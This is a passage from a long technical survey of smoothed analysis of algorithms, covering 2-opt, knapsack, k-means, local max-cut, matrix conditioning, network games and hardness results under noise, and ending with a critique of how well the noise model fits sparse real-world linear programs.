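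$$\Pr[T \ge t] \;\le\; n^4 \varphi \cdot \frac{n}{t} \;=\; \frac{n^5\varphi}{t}.$$

The expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities over all $t$. That looks like trouble, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. But the tour gets shorter with every step, so 2-opt never sees the same tour twice, and there are fewer than $n!$ tours. We can stop the sum there:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; n^5\varphi \sum_{t=1}^{n!} \frac{1}{t} \;\approx\; n^6\varphi \ln n.$$

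The $n!$ contributes only a factor of about $n \ln n$, because the sum grows logarithmically. For 100 cities and $\varphi = 100$, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps. The bound holds for every starting tour and every way of choosing among the available exchanges, because the argument considers all possible exchanges at once.

The same calculation works for other kinds of local search. *Smoothed Analysis of the k-Swap Neighborhood for Makespan Scheduling* (2024) applies it to a method that exchanges up to $k$ jobs at a time between machines so that all the work finishes earlier. For this method, the smallest relevant gap is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $2^{k+1}n^k\varphi\alpha$, and the number of possible schedules replaces $n!$.

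A more careful analysis of 2-opt gives a much better bound. With independent edge lengths, Englert and his coauthors prove a bound of about $n^3\varphi$ when every pair of cities has an edge. For cities in space, analysts look at pairs of steps that share an edge. Both steps can be tiny only if two near-coincidences happen together. If the probability of that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$, the sum over $t$ stays finite even if $t$ is not capped at $n!$.

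### Cities on a map

Real distances are not independent, since moving one city changes the lengths of all its edges. In the planar version of the model, the adversary picks a distribution for each city's position, and $\varphi$ caps the probability per unit of area. Englert and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps is then at most of order

$$n^{4+1/3}\,\log(n\varphi)\,\varphi^{8/3}.$$

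If distances follow a street grid instead of straight lines, the bound improves to $n^4\varphi$. It also improves if the algorithm starts from a tour built by inserting each city where it adds the least length. Such a tour leaves less length to remove, which lowers the exponent of $n$ for straight-line distances in the plane from about 4.33 to 3.83.

These bounds weaken when applied to Gaussian noise. A Gaussian position in $d$ dimensions has a peak density of order $1/\sigma^d$, so the dependence on the noise worsens with every added dimension. *Smoothed Analysis of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the TSP under Gaussian Noise* (Künnemann, Manthey and Veenstra, 2023) gives a simpler proof with bounds polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$, but the proof needs at least four dimensions. *Improved Smoothed Analysis of 2-Opt for the Euclidean TSP* (Manthey and van Rhijn, 2022) analyzes Gaussian noise directly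 in every dimension from two upward and improves all the earlier Gaussian bounds. Its analysis first fixes some of the distances between cities and then uses the randomness left in the angles between edges.

Smoothed analysis can also be applied to the quality of the final tour. In the plane, 2-opt can get stuck on a tour longer than the best one by a factor of order $\log n/\log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of cities. Künnemann and colleagues show that under Gaussian noise the expected factor is at most of order $\log(1/\sigma)$, regardless of the number of cities. In practice, the tour is only a few percent longer than the best one, far below either bound.

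### The knapsack problem

In a knapsack problem, there are $n$ items, each with a weight and a profit, and the goal is to choose the most profitable selection that stays within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time in the worst case would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Yet simple methods solve practical cases quickly.

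One of them, the Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm, keeps only selections that are Pareto-optimal. A selection is Pareto-optimal if no other selection is lighter without being less profitable, or more profitable without being heavier. Manthey and Röglin use three items with weights 8, 4 and 6 and profits 6, 5 and 4. Taking only the third item is worse than taking only the second, which is lighter and more profitable, and for the same reason taking the first and third is worse than taking the first and second. The other six selections are Pareto-optimal, and with a weight limit of 13 the best of them has weight 12 and profit 11.

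The algorithm adds the items one at a time and discards the beaten selections after each addition, so its running time depends on how many selections remain. These are called Pareto-optimal. If the items have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each profit equals the weight, no selection beats another and all $2^n$ remain. Beier and Vöcking showed that noise prevents this, with a bound of order $n^4\varphi$ on the expected number of Pareto-optimal selections. A later paper by Beier and others lowered the bound to order $n^2\varphi$.

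The better bound has a short proof. Suppose the weights are noisy and lie between 0 and 1, while the adversary sets the profits exactly. The proof for noisy profits is symmetric. We divide the range of total weights, from 0 to $n$, into slices so thin that no slice contains two selections. We need the probability that a given slice, from $t$ to $t + \varepsilon$, contains a Pareto-optimal selection.

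Let $A$ be the most profitable selection that weighs at most $t$, and let $B$ be the lightest selection more profitable than $A$. If the slice contains any Pareto-optimal selection, it contains $B$. Since $B$ is heavier than $A$, it includes some item $i$ that $A$ lacks. Now hold every weight fixed except that of item $i$. This settles which selection is $A$, because $A$ does not include the item. It also settles which one is $B$, because the unknown weight adds the same amount to every candidate. The weight of $B$ is then a fixed number plus the weight of item $i$, and it lands in the slice with probability at most $\varphi\varepsilon$. There are $n$ possible items and $n/\varepsilon$ slices, so the expected number of Pareto-optimal selections is at most

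$$n \cdot \varphi\varepsilon \cdot \frac{n}{\varepsilon} = n^2\varphi,$$

plus one for the empty selection. For 50 items and $\varphi = 100$, that is 250,000, compared with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, selections in all. The running time of the algorithm is of order $n^3\varphi$.

The knapsack result holds for any collection of allowed selections, so it also covers choosing a route through a network to balance travel time against cost. With $d$ noisy objectives besides the exact one, the bound becomes $n^{2d}\varphi^{d(d+1)/2}$, which is still polynomial for fixed $d$.

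Beier and Vöcking used a similar trick to bound the gap between the best and second-best selections. These two differ in some item, and if their values are within $s$ of each other, then so are the best selection with that item and the best one without it. For any one item, this happens with probability at most $2\varphi s$, so with $N$ items the gap is below $s$ with probability at most $2\varphi N s$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of selections, which may be exponential.

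A larger gap means the best choice survives larger errors in the data. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, studies this for matching $n$ workers to $n$ jobs at the lowest total cost. There are $n^2$ costs, so Beier and Vöcking's lemma guarantees a gap of order $\sigma/n^2$ at any fixed confidence level. Friedlander raises this guarantee to order $\sigma/(n\sqrt{\log n})$.

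### Clustering with k-means

The k-means method sorts $n$ data points into $k$ clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The method is popular largely because it is fast in practice, although its worst-case running time is exponential in $k$.

The proof for 2-opt tracked the length of the tour. The proof for k-means tracks the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centers, which falls in every round. Moving a center with $m$ points by a distance $\delta$ lowers the sum by $m\delta^2$. Reassigning a point that lies a distance $h$ beyond the boundary between two centers $D$ apart lowers it by $2hD$. A round can therefore make little progress only if every center barely moves and every reassigned point lies almost exactly on a boundary.

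Noise makes a series of such rounds unlikely. If the centers stay nearly still for a few rounds, so do the boundaries, and with high probability at least one reassigned point lies well away from its boundary. Manthey and Röglin trace this idea through a series of papers. The first version gave a bound polynomial in $n^k$ and $1/\sigma$, which is useless for many clusters. A finer classification of the rounds then gave a bound of order

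$$\frac{n^{34}\,k^{34}\,d^8\,\log^4 n}{\sigma^6}$$

for points in $d$ dimensions.

### Splitting a network in two

Counting near-coincidences one by one is not always enough. The max-cut problem is to divide a network into two groups so that the links between them have the largest possible total weight. The FLIP algorithm moves one vertex at a time to the other group whenever that increases the total. It works well in practice, but Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, construct networks with at most four links per vertex on which FLIP takes exponentially many steps, no matter which vertex it moves at each step.

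When a vertex moves, each of its links enters or leaves the total, depending on where the neighbor is, so the improvement is a sum of link weights with plus and minus signs. A vertex with $r$ neighbors has $2^r$ possible sign patterns, and each pattern gives a positive improvement below $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varphi\varepsilon$. If every vertex has at most $\log_2 n$ neighbors, there are at most $n^2$ patterns in total, and the argument for 2-opt still works. But in a network of 100 vertices that are all linked to one another, each vertex has $2^{99}$ patterns, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

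Combining several moves avoids this problem. If a vertex moves across and later moves back, its links to neighbors that stayed put in the meantime cancel out, so the combined improvement depends on far fewer signs. In *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) show that a long sequence of moves is very unlikely to consist only of tiny improvements. Their bound for arbitrary networks is $\varphi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. This is slightly more than polynomial because the exponent grows with $n$, though very slowly. Squaring the number of vertices multiplies the exponent by only about 1.4.

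The first polynomial bound for complete networks, where every two vertices are linked, was $\varphi^5 n^{15.1}$. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) reduces it to $\varphi\, n^{7.83}$.

A small change to the algorithm can remove the guarantee. The 3-FLIP algorithm may move up to three vertices at once, and Michel and Scott prove that on some networks it can take $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ steps, meaning an exponent at least proportional to $\sqrt n$, even if every weight is completely random. With $n$ random weights and a free choice of signs, there are so many possible sums that some sum comes exponentially close to any target in a wide range. Michel and Scott use these near-coincidences to construct a very long series of tiny improvements. Their long runs include moves of three vertices where moving just one would have gained more, so a version of 3-FLIP that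 always takes the largest gain might still be fast.

### Matrices that are nearly singular

Near-coincidences also cause trouble in numerical computing, where the concern is accuracy as well as speed. A square matrix $A$ is singular if one of its columns is a combination of the others, and then the equations $Ax = b$ have either no solution or infinitely many. If $A$ is merely close to singular, there is a single solution, but small errors in the data can change it enormously. The condition number

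$$\kappa(A) = \|A\| \cdot \|A^{-1}\|$$

measures how much such errors can grow, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The distance from $A$ to the nearest singular matrix is exactly $1/\|A^{-1}\|$, so a large condition number means that, relative to the size of $A$, a singular matrix is close by.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of an $n \times n$ matrix, and then we fix all the columns except one. The fixed columns lie in a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The remaining column is within $\varepsilon$ of the hyperplane only if its component perpendicular to the hyperplane falls in an interval of length $2\varepsilon$. That component has a density of at most $0.4/\sigma$, so the probability is at most $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, wherever the adversary put the column.

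Summing this over the $n$ columns and converting column distances into matrix distances multiplies the bound by $n^{3/2}$. A noisy matrix therefore lies within $\eta$ of a singular one with probability at most $0.8\,n^{3/2}\eta/\sigma$. For $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the nearest singular matrix is more than $10^{-7}$ away with probability over 99%. If the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of about 1, solving the equations then loses about seven of the sixteen digits of ordinary computer arithmetic.

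Condition numbers can also control running time. Interior-point methods solve linear programs by moving through the inside of the feasible region, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of a condition number. Bürgisser and Amelunxen (2018), in *Robust Smoothed Analysis of a Condition Number for Linear Programming*, bound the expected logarithm for a wide class of noise distributions, including some whose density is infinite at the base input. Making the noise ten times smaller adds only about 14 to their bound. Spielman and Teng considered this logarithmic dependence on noise too strong to require of every algorithm.

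### Games on networks

In the two-player games mentioned earlier, a token moves along the links of a network forever. Each position belongs to either Max or Min, who chooses the next link and so determines the next reward. Max wants a high payoff and Min wants a low one. In a mean-payoff game, the payoff is the long-run average reward. In a discounted game, it is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 after each move.

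Policy iteration starts with a fixed choice at each of one player's positions, computes the opponent's best reply, switches to better links, and repeats. The number of rounds is at most about

$$\frac{6m}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$$

with $n$ positions and $m$ links, so the method is fast unless $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1. To solve a mean-payoff game this way, we need a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that the best choices are the same in both games. When two choices are almost equally good, a tiny change in $\gamma$ can reverse their order, and $\gamma$ may then have to be exponentially close to 1. Noise on the rewards separates such near-ties, so that a $\gamma$ a moderate distance from 1 usually works.

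The first proof based on this idea appeared in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (Loff, 2024, joint work with Mateusz Skomra). It covered only a restricted class of networks on which every starting position has the same value, and it bounded the running time only with high probability. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* extends the result to all networks and also bounds the expected running time. The number of strategies is finite, which limits how much very rare near-ties can add to the expected running time, just as $n!$ did for 2-opt. In *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, Loff and Skomra (2026) independently proved a high-probability bound for all networks. They also analyzed value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each position's value.

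When these papers appeared, nobody knew of a polynomial worst-case guarantee for such games. In October 2026, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms, whose running time is only slightly more than polynomial, for several kinds of games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached a similar result by a more general method. In late November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm that solves every discounted or mean-payoff game of the kind described here in polynomial time, whatever the rewards and however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

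Their algorithm needs no noise to rule out near-ties. In each round it at least halves the gap between the payoffs that the two players' current strategies guarantee. The gap can become extremely small, but its possible sizes cluster in polynomially many ranges, and a polynomial number of halvings is enough to cross each range. The smoothed theorems still help explain why policy iteration, a much older method, is fast in practice.

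Neither result carries over fully to games in which the link at some positions is chosen at random. With $k$ such positions, the exponent in the bound of Lu and colleagues grows in proportion to $2^k$. Loff also cites a counterexample by Christ and Yannakakis in which the standard form of policy iteration does not run in polynomial time even under smoothed analysis, although the game has only one player.

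### What the proofs need, and how loose they are

Each successful proof relies on a random number that would break the near-coincidence if it changed slightly while everything else stayed fixed. This number is the length of one edge in 2-opt and the weight of one item in the knapsack problem. The proof also has to limit the possible near-coincidences to a polynomial number. For FLIP, this requires considering long sequences of moves, and for 3-FLIP this step fails.

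The resulting bounds are often far too high to predict running times. For 1,000 cities spread uniformly over a square, the planar bound for 2-opt is about $7 \times 10^{13}$ steps if we ignore constant factors, while the observed number is well under a million. For k-means with 1,000 points in the plane, ten clusters and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound above is about $10^{148}$ rounds.

Much of the excess in the 2-opt bound comes from treating every step as the smallest possible, when most real steps shorten the tour by far more. The bound also covers the worst starting tour and the worst series of exchanges, though nobody would deliberately choose either. The knapsack bound avoids these weaknesses by counting the surviving selections directly. For 50 items and $\varphi = 100$, it limits the expected work to roughly ten million operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

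## When does random noise fail to make a problem easier?

The proofs for the simplex method, 2-opt and the knapsack problem all work because slow inputs are rare around every base input. Several important problems instead behave like the artificial example in which bad inputs made up a hundredth of every tiny cell, and some do so even under a lot of noise.

### Isolated and dense hard inputs

Random noise fails to make a problem easier when the inputs near a hard input are also hard, because noise then only replaces one hard input with another. If nearly all the nearby inputs are easy, as with large Klee-Minty cubes, the hard input is isolated and noise will almost certainly turn it into an easy one. In *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Networks*, Dinitz, Gilbert and colleagues (2015) call a lower bound "fragile" if it rests on isolated hard inputs and "robust" if it rests on hard inputs surrounded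 by others. They argue that a fragile bound probably matters little in practice.

To prove that a problem stays hard under noise, researchers show that an algorithm that is fast on noisy inputs would also yield a fast algorithm for some problem that computer scientists believe has none. Sometimes hardness of approximation is enough, because if an exact solution to a noisy input is always an approximate solution to the base input, then a problem that is hard even to approximate must stay hard under noise. But Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* that most of the interesting open problems in smoothed analysis have approximation algorithms, so this argument rarely applies.

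### Problems that are hard only with long numbers

One large class of problems has a simple test for whether noise helps. Beier and Vöcking studied this class in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization*. Each problem consists of $n$ yes-or-no choices, and only some combinations of choices are allowed. Each "yes" adds a given value to a total, and the task is to find the allowed combination with the lowest (or highest) total. Noise changes the values, while the adversary controls exactly which combinations are allowed.

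Whether random noise makes a problem easier depends on whether the problem is easy when its numbers are small. Suppose a knapsack problem has $n$ items whose profits are whole numbers no larger than $C$. Every selection has a total profit between 0 and $nC$. We can keep a table of the lightest selection for each possible total and update it as we add items one by one, which takes about $n^2C$ steps. For 50 items and profits up to 1,000, that is 2.5 million steps. But a profit with 60 binary digits can be as large as $10^{18}$, which makes the table far too big to be practical.

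A running time like $n^2C$ is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them. If we wrote the numbers in unary, as rows of tally marks, it would be polynomial in the length of the input.

A problem in this class has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when a randomized algorithm solves it in pseudo-polynomial time. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) traces this theorem through a series of papers, from Beier and Vöcking to Röglin and Teng.

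To see why a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is enough, recall that the gap between the best and second-best combinations is smaller than $s$ with probability at most $2n\varphi s$. If we keep only the first $b$ binary digits after the point, the difference between any two combinations changes by less than $n2^{-b}$. Rounding can therefore change the winner with probability at most

$$2n\varphi \cdot n2^{-b} = 2n^2\varphi\,2^{-b}.$$

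For $n = 50$ and $\varphi = 100$, 26 binary digits bring this below 1%. The rounded numbers are then whole numbers up to about 67 million. In general, they only need to grow in proportion to $n^2\varphi$, so the pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves the rounded problem in polynomial time.

An algorithm that must always be right has to check its answer and retry with more digits if the gap is too small. Each extra digit is half as likely to be needed as the one before. If the running time is proportional to $C$, each digit also doubles the running time, so the two effects cancel and the expected time stays polynomial. If the running time grows as $C^2$, each digit quadruples it, and the expected time is no longer polynomial. Beier and Vöcking avoided this problem by using a more lenient definition of polynomial smoothed complexity that isn't based on expected running time. *Smoothed Analysis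 of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) reports that Röglin and Teng (2009) then proved that every pseudo-polynomial algorithm leads to one with polynomial expected running time.

Random noise can fail to make the traveling salesman problem easier. Suppose 100 cities are connected by edges that all have length 1 or 2. Add to each length an independent random number between 0 and 0.01. A tour uses 100 edges, so it gets longer by less than 1. Since all tours originally had whole-number lengths, the shortest tour after the noise was also a shortest tour before it. If we scale the lengths to lie between 0 and 1, $\varphi$ is only about 200.

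An algorithm that handled such noise in expected polynomial time would therefore find the shortest tour in every network with lengths 1 and 2. That problem is already NP-hard, because it includes deciding whether a tour can visit every city using only edges of length 1. The algorithm would put every NP problem in ZPP, the class of problems that some randomized algorithm always answers correctly in expected polynomial time. Few researchers believe this is possible. The same argument works for whole numbers up to $C$ with $\varphi$ around $nC$, so any algorithm that is fast under noise also gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

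Knapsack problems are hard only when their numbers are long, and noise randomizes all but the leading digits. The difficulty of the tour problem lies in the pattern of short and long edges, which noise on the lengths doesn't change. Approximation is trivial here, since every tour is at most twice as long as the shortest, but finding the shortest tour remains hard under noise. This is consistent with the fast smoothed running time of 2-opt, which may stop at a tour that isn't the shortest.

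Röglin notes that the theorem agrees with experience, since finding the shortest tour through many cities still takes a lot of computing, unlike solving practical knapsack problems. But the adversary in this model can choose any network. Real road networks have structure that may make the problem easier, and adding noise to the lengths does not represent that structure.

### Equilibria of two-player games

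Suppose two players each have $n$ actions, and two $n \times n$ tables list their payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, usually randomized, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium can be found by linear programming. The Lemke-Howson algorithm handles other games. It resembles the simplex method and, like it, is fast in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case, so Spielman and Teng conjectured that noise would make these games easy as well.

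Every game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Computer scientists measure that difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, whose standard problem is End-of-Line. In this problem, each node of an enormous network has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another path end, which must exist. Following the path works, but it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

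Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that the conjecture fails for small noise. If noise changes no payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, a player who follows an equilibrium of the noisy game could gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies in the original game. They proved that even such approximate equilibria are hard to find when $\varepsilon$ is one over a polynomial in $n$. Still, they conjectured that noise of constant size, which doesn't shrink as the game grows, would make the problem easy.

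Their argument can't settle the case of constant $\varepsilon$, because an older algorithm finds approximate equilibria in about $n^{\log n}$ steps. Boodaghians and colleagues disproved this conjecture too, using a different argument. The adversary picks all the payoffs between −1 and 1, and independent noise of up to some small constant $\varepsilon$ then changes each one. Finding an exact equilibrium of the noisy game remains as hard as any problem in PPAD. The theorem assumes that no randomized algorithm solves every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

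The proof starts with a small hard game and makes many copies of each action, so that every payoff becomes a large block of equal payoffs. If the players spread their probability over many copies, the noise within each block averages out and the original payoff remains. But a player might concentrate on a few copies where the noise is favorable. To prevent this, the proof adds a random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An outcome that is unusually good for one player is then unusually bad for the other, so equilibria that use only a few actions almost never occur. Adding up each player's probabilities over the copies of each action gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

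The random game has to be of this special kind. If both players' payoffs were independent random numbers, then with probability about 63% the game would have an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, and a computer could find it by trying all pairs of actions. Extremely large noise would therefore make games easy. But at the theorem's noise level, the problem stays hard even if an algorithm needs to succeed on only a vanishing share of the noise draws, so almost all games in the neighborhood are hard.

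The construction turns a game with $n^{0.01}$ actions per player into one with $n$, so a hard game with 10 actions per player would become one with $10^{100}$. The theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that works on noisy versions of every base game, but it doesn't show that noisy games of realistic size are hard.

### Learning a hidden neural network

A neural network can be seen as a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in the networks considered here, replaces negative results with zero. The depth is the number of layers. In the learning problem, an unknown network labels random inputs with its outputs. The learner receives these examples and must produce a program, of any form, that predicts the outputs with a small average squared error.

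The adversary picks the hidden network's weights, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then changes each of them. Earlier work suggested that such noise could make the network easier to learn. A 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and others efficiently learns depth-2 networks if the inputs are Gaussian and the weight matrix isn't close to singular, and noise makes a nearly singular matrix unlikely.

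Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) prove in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, under a cryptographic assumption, that noise does not always make neural networks easier to learn. With Gaussian inputs and noisy weights, learning is already hard at depth 3. At depth 2, it is hard if the inputs start as lists of independent random zeros and ones, even after Gaussian noise is added to both the inputs and the weights. This depth-2 case differs from the efficient one only in the distribution of the inputs.

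Their assumption concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. A generator is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Daniely and colleagues assume that for every power $s > 1$ there is a local generator that turns $n$ bits into $n^s$ bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from random ones. The proof hides the seed in the network's weights. Each example specifies which seed bits to combine, and its label is the resulting output bit. A learner that could predict new labels would show that the bits aren't random, since nobody can predict random bits.

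The noise here may be much smaller than in the theorem about games. The adversary chooses $\sigma$, and an efficient learner may take time polynomial in $1/\sigma$, so it is allowed more time when $\sigma$ is small. The hidden networks are also designed to conceal a secret. Engineers routinely train far deeper networks on real data, so their data and networks must be easier for some reason that a little Gaussian noise does not capture.

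### The assumptions after October 2026

All three hardness results rest on unproven assumptions, and a famous assumption of this sort has just turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. It stated that this takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

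$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

By late November there was also a simpler refutation, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

This barely shortens the running time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this design saves time on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis.

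The result for the tour problem does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It fails only if randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in expected polynomial time, and the running time that refuted ETH is far from polynomial. In late November it was still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has a polynomial-time algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, then raised it when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

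The main theorem about noisy games doesn't need ETH either, since it assumes only that PPAD problems have no randomized polynomial-time algorithm. A stronger assumption, called ETH for PPAD, implies that solving noisy games takes exponential time. It says that End-of-Line takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ steps, where the tilde allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm saves only a factor of that kind, so ETH for PPAD was not refuted along with ETH. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (October 2026) still relies on it. Even if End-of-Line took only $2^{n^\alpha}$ steps for some small fixed $\alpha$, the theorem of Boodaghians and colleagues would give a bound of the same general form for noisy games.

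An attacker could use the new 3-SAT algorithms to recover a local generator's seed slightly faster than before. This does not contradict the assumption behind the learning result, which excludes only polynomial-time attacks. A specific candidate generator had withstood all known attacks when Daniely and colleagues wrote. Like the assumption about PPAD, the learning assumption could still fail even if P and NP differ.

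### Graphs, formulas and rankings

Gaussian noise makes sense for a price or a distance, but not for a graph (a set of nodes with links between some of them), because a link is either there or not. Logical formulas and sentences of text have the same problem. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a random typo is a different kind of error from a random synonym. For such inputs, an analyst has to decide which changes count as small and how likely each one is.

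*Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) studies elections where each vote is a ranking of the candidates. It explains that the Beier-Vöcking theorem applies only when the noise changes real numbers and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. A ranking contains no such numbers, so the theorem doesn't settle whether noise makes these election problems easier.

Discrete noise can also destroy the answer along with the difficulty. Take a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 conditions per variable, each asking that at least one of three statements such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false" hold. Now reverse each statement with probability 0.1. For any fixed choice of truth values, each statement ends up false with probability at least 0.1, so each condition fails with probability at least 0.001. With $n$ variables, the expected number of choices that satisfy everything is at most

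$$2^n \cdot 0.999^{1000n} \approx 0.74^n.$$

For 100 variables, that is below $10^{-12}$. The noisy formula almost certainly has no solution, even if the adversary's original formula had one, so an algorithm that always answered "no" would nearly always be right.

The difficulty of the tour problem with lengths 1 and 2 depends on the kind of noise. Small changes to the lengths leave it as hard as before. But if noise instead turns each long edge into a short one with probability $2\ln n/n$ (about 1.4% for 1,000 cities), a classical theorem about random graphs implies that the network almost certainly contains a tour made only of short edges, whatever lengths the adversary chose. The problem was NP-hard because it is hard to decide whether such a tour exists, and with this noise the answer is almost always yes.

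Often the noise must also produce an input that the original problem allows. Dinitz and colleagues study communication networks whose links change in every round. The adversary fixes the sequence of networks in advance, and random noise then adds or removes up to $k$ links in each round. For two of their three problems, the network must stay connected, so they draw the random changes only from those that keep it connected.

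Random changes to the network help much more with some of the three problems than with others. Without noise, a message that moves to a random neighbor in each round may need exponentially many rounds to reach a given node. With one random change per round ($k = 1$), the expected number is at most of order $n^3$. If every node that has a message passes it to all its neighbors, one change per round reduces the time until everyone has it from order $n$ to $n^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. But when the task is to collect data from all the nodes at as few nodes as possible, noise improves the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor, even when $k$ is nearly as large as $n$.

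Sometimes noise helps only if there is enough of it. Dey, Dufoulon and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS*, consider a network of computers that must select a group of nodes with no two linked and every other node linked to at least one in the group. In each round, nodes can exchange messages only with their neighbors. In the worst case, this takes at least about $\log n/\log\log n$ rounds. If each possible link appears or disappears with probability $\beta\ln n/n$, for a large enough constant $\beta$, then order $\sqrt{\log n}$ rounds are enough. But if the probability is even slightly below $\frac{1}{2}\ln n/n$, some base networks still need as many rounds as the worst case. In a network of a million nodes, this lower noise level changes about seven links per node on average, but leaves about a thousand nodes with exactly the links the adversary gave them.

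## How well does the noise model match real inputs?

A shadow vertex simplex method provably needs only a polynomial number of pivot steps in expectation when Gaussian noise perturbs every constraint. This theorem explains why linear programs take so few pivot steps in practice only if real programs resemble the noisy ones in the respects that the proof uses.

In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Eleon Bach, Alexander Black, Sophie Huiberts and Sean Kafer dispute the second claim. Bach and Huiberts have themselves contributed to smoothed analysis, proving the $\sigma^{-1/2}$ bound, the best so far.

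### What the noise could stand for

The most literal way to read the noise is as measurement error. Spielman and Teng expected algorithms with low smoothed complexity to do well because most real data is "inherently noisy", and Roughgarden's defense of business programs uses the same idea. Manthey and Röglin add surveys, where the data come from a random subset of a population. On this reading, real noise entered the data before the solver received the program, and $\sigma$ is the size of the error.

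The noise could also represent rounding, since computers store numbers with finitely many digits. Ordinary double precision keeps about 16 digits, so $\sigma$ would be around $10^{-16}$. For the earlier example with 100 variables and 1,000 constraints, the leading term of the best bound is then about $10^{15}$ pivot steps. The bound is still polynomial, but it is too large to explain why the method takes only about a thousand steps.

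On the third reading, the noise is hypothetical and only expresses the idea that hard inputs are isolated among easy ones, so a user would have to be unlucky to meet one. This reading requires no model of how the data arose, but it does assume that real inputs are no more likely to be hard than their neighbors are.

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* treats this flexibility as a weakness of smoothed analysis as a scientific theory. Evidence against one reading does not refute the other two, so it is hard to say what would count against the explanation as a whole.

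### Real programs are mostly zeros

In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero. With 10,000 variables, that is fewer than ten per constraint on average. A constraint on one warehouse's storage, for example, has a coefficient of exactly zero for every product kept elsewhere, because those products take up none of its space. Adding Gaussian noise to every coefficient turns these zeros into small non-zero numbers. In a program with 10,000 variables and 10,000 constraints, the number of non-zero coefficients rises from under 100,000 to 100 million.

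With probability 1, a noisy program has no zero coefficients, so sparse programs contribute nothing to the expected running time. The theorem would still be true if the simplex method took exponential time on every sparse program. Nobody thinks it does, but the theorem provides no evidence against it.

Spielman and Teng raised the problem in their original paper. They suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries, or multiplying each entry by a random factor close to 1, and left open whether the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity under multiplicative noise.

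For one pivot rule the answer is no under either kind. Bland's rule, which picks the lowest-numbered improving variable, is the one that visits every corner of the Klee-Minty cube. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* takes a cube with a tilt of 1/4 and perturbs only its non-zero entries. To see why the long path survives, consider how $x_1$ affects the height $x_{30}$. Ordinary noise ruins the path by linking the two directly. If the zeros stay, $x_1$ can reach $x_{30}$ only through $x_2$, $x_3$ and so on, and its effect is a product of 29 tilts,

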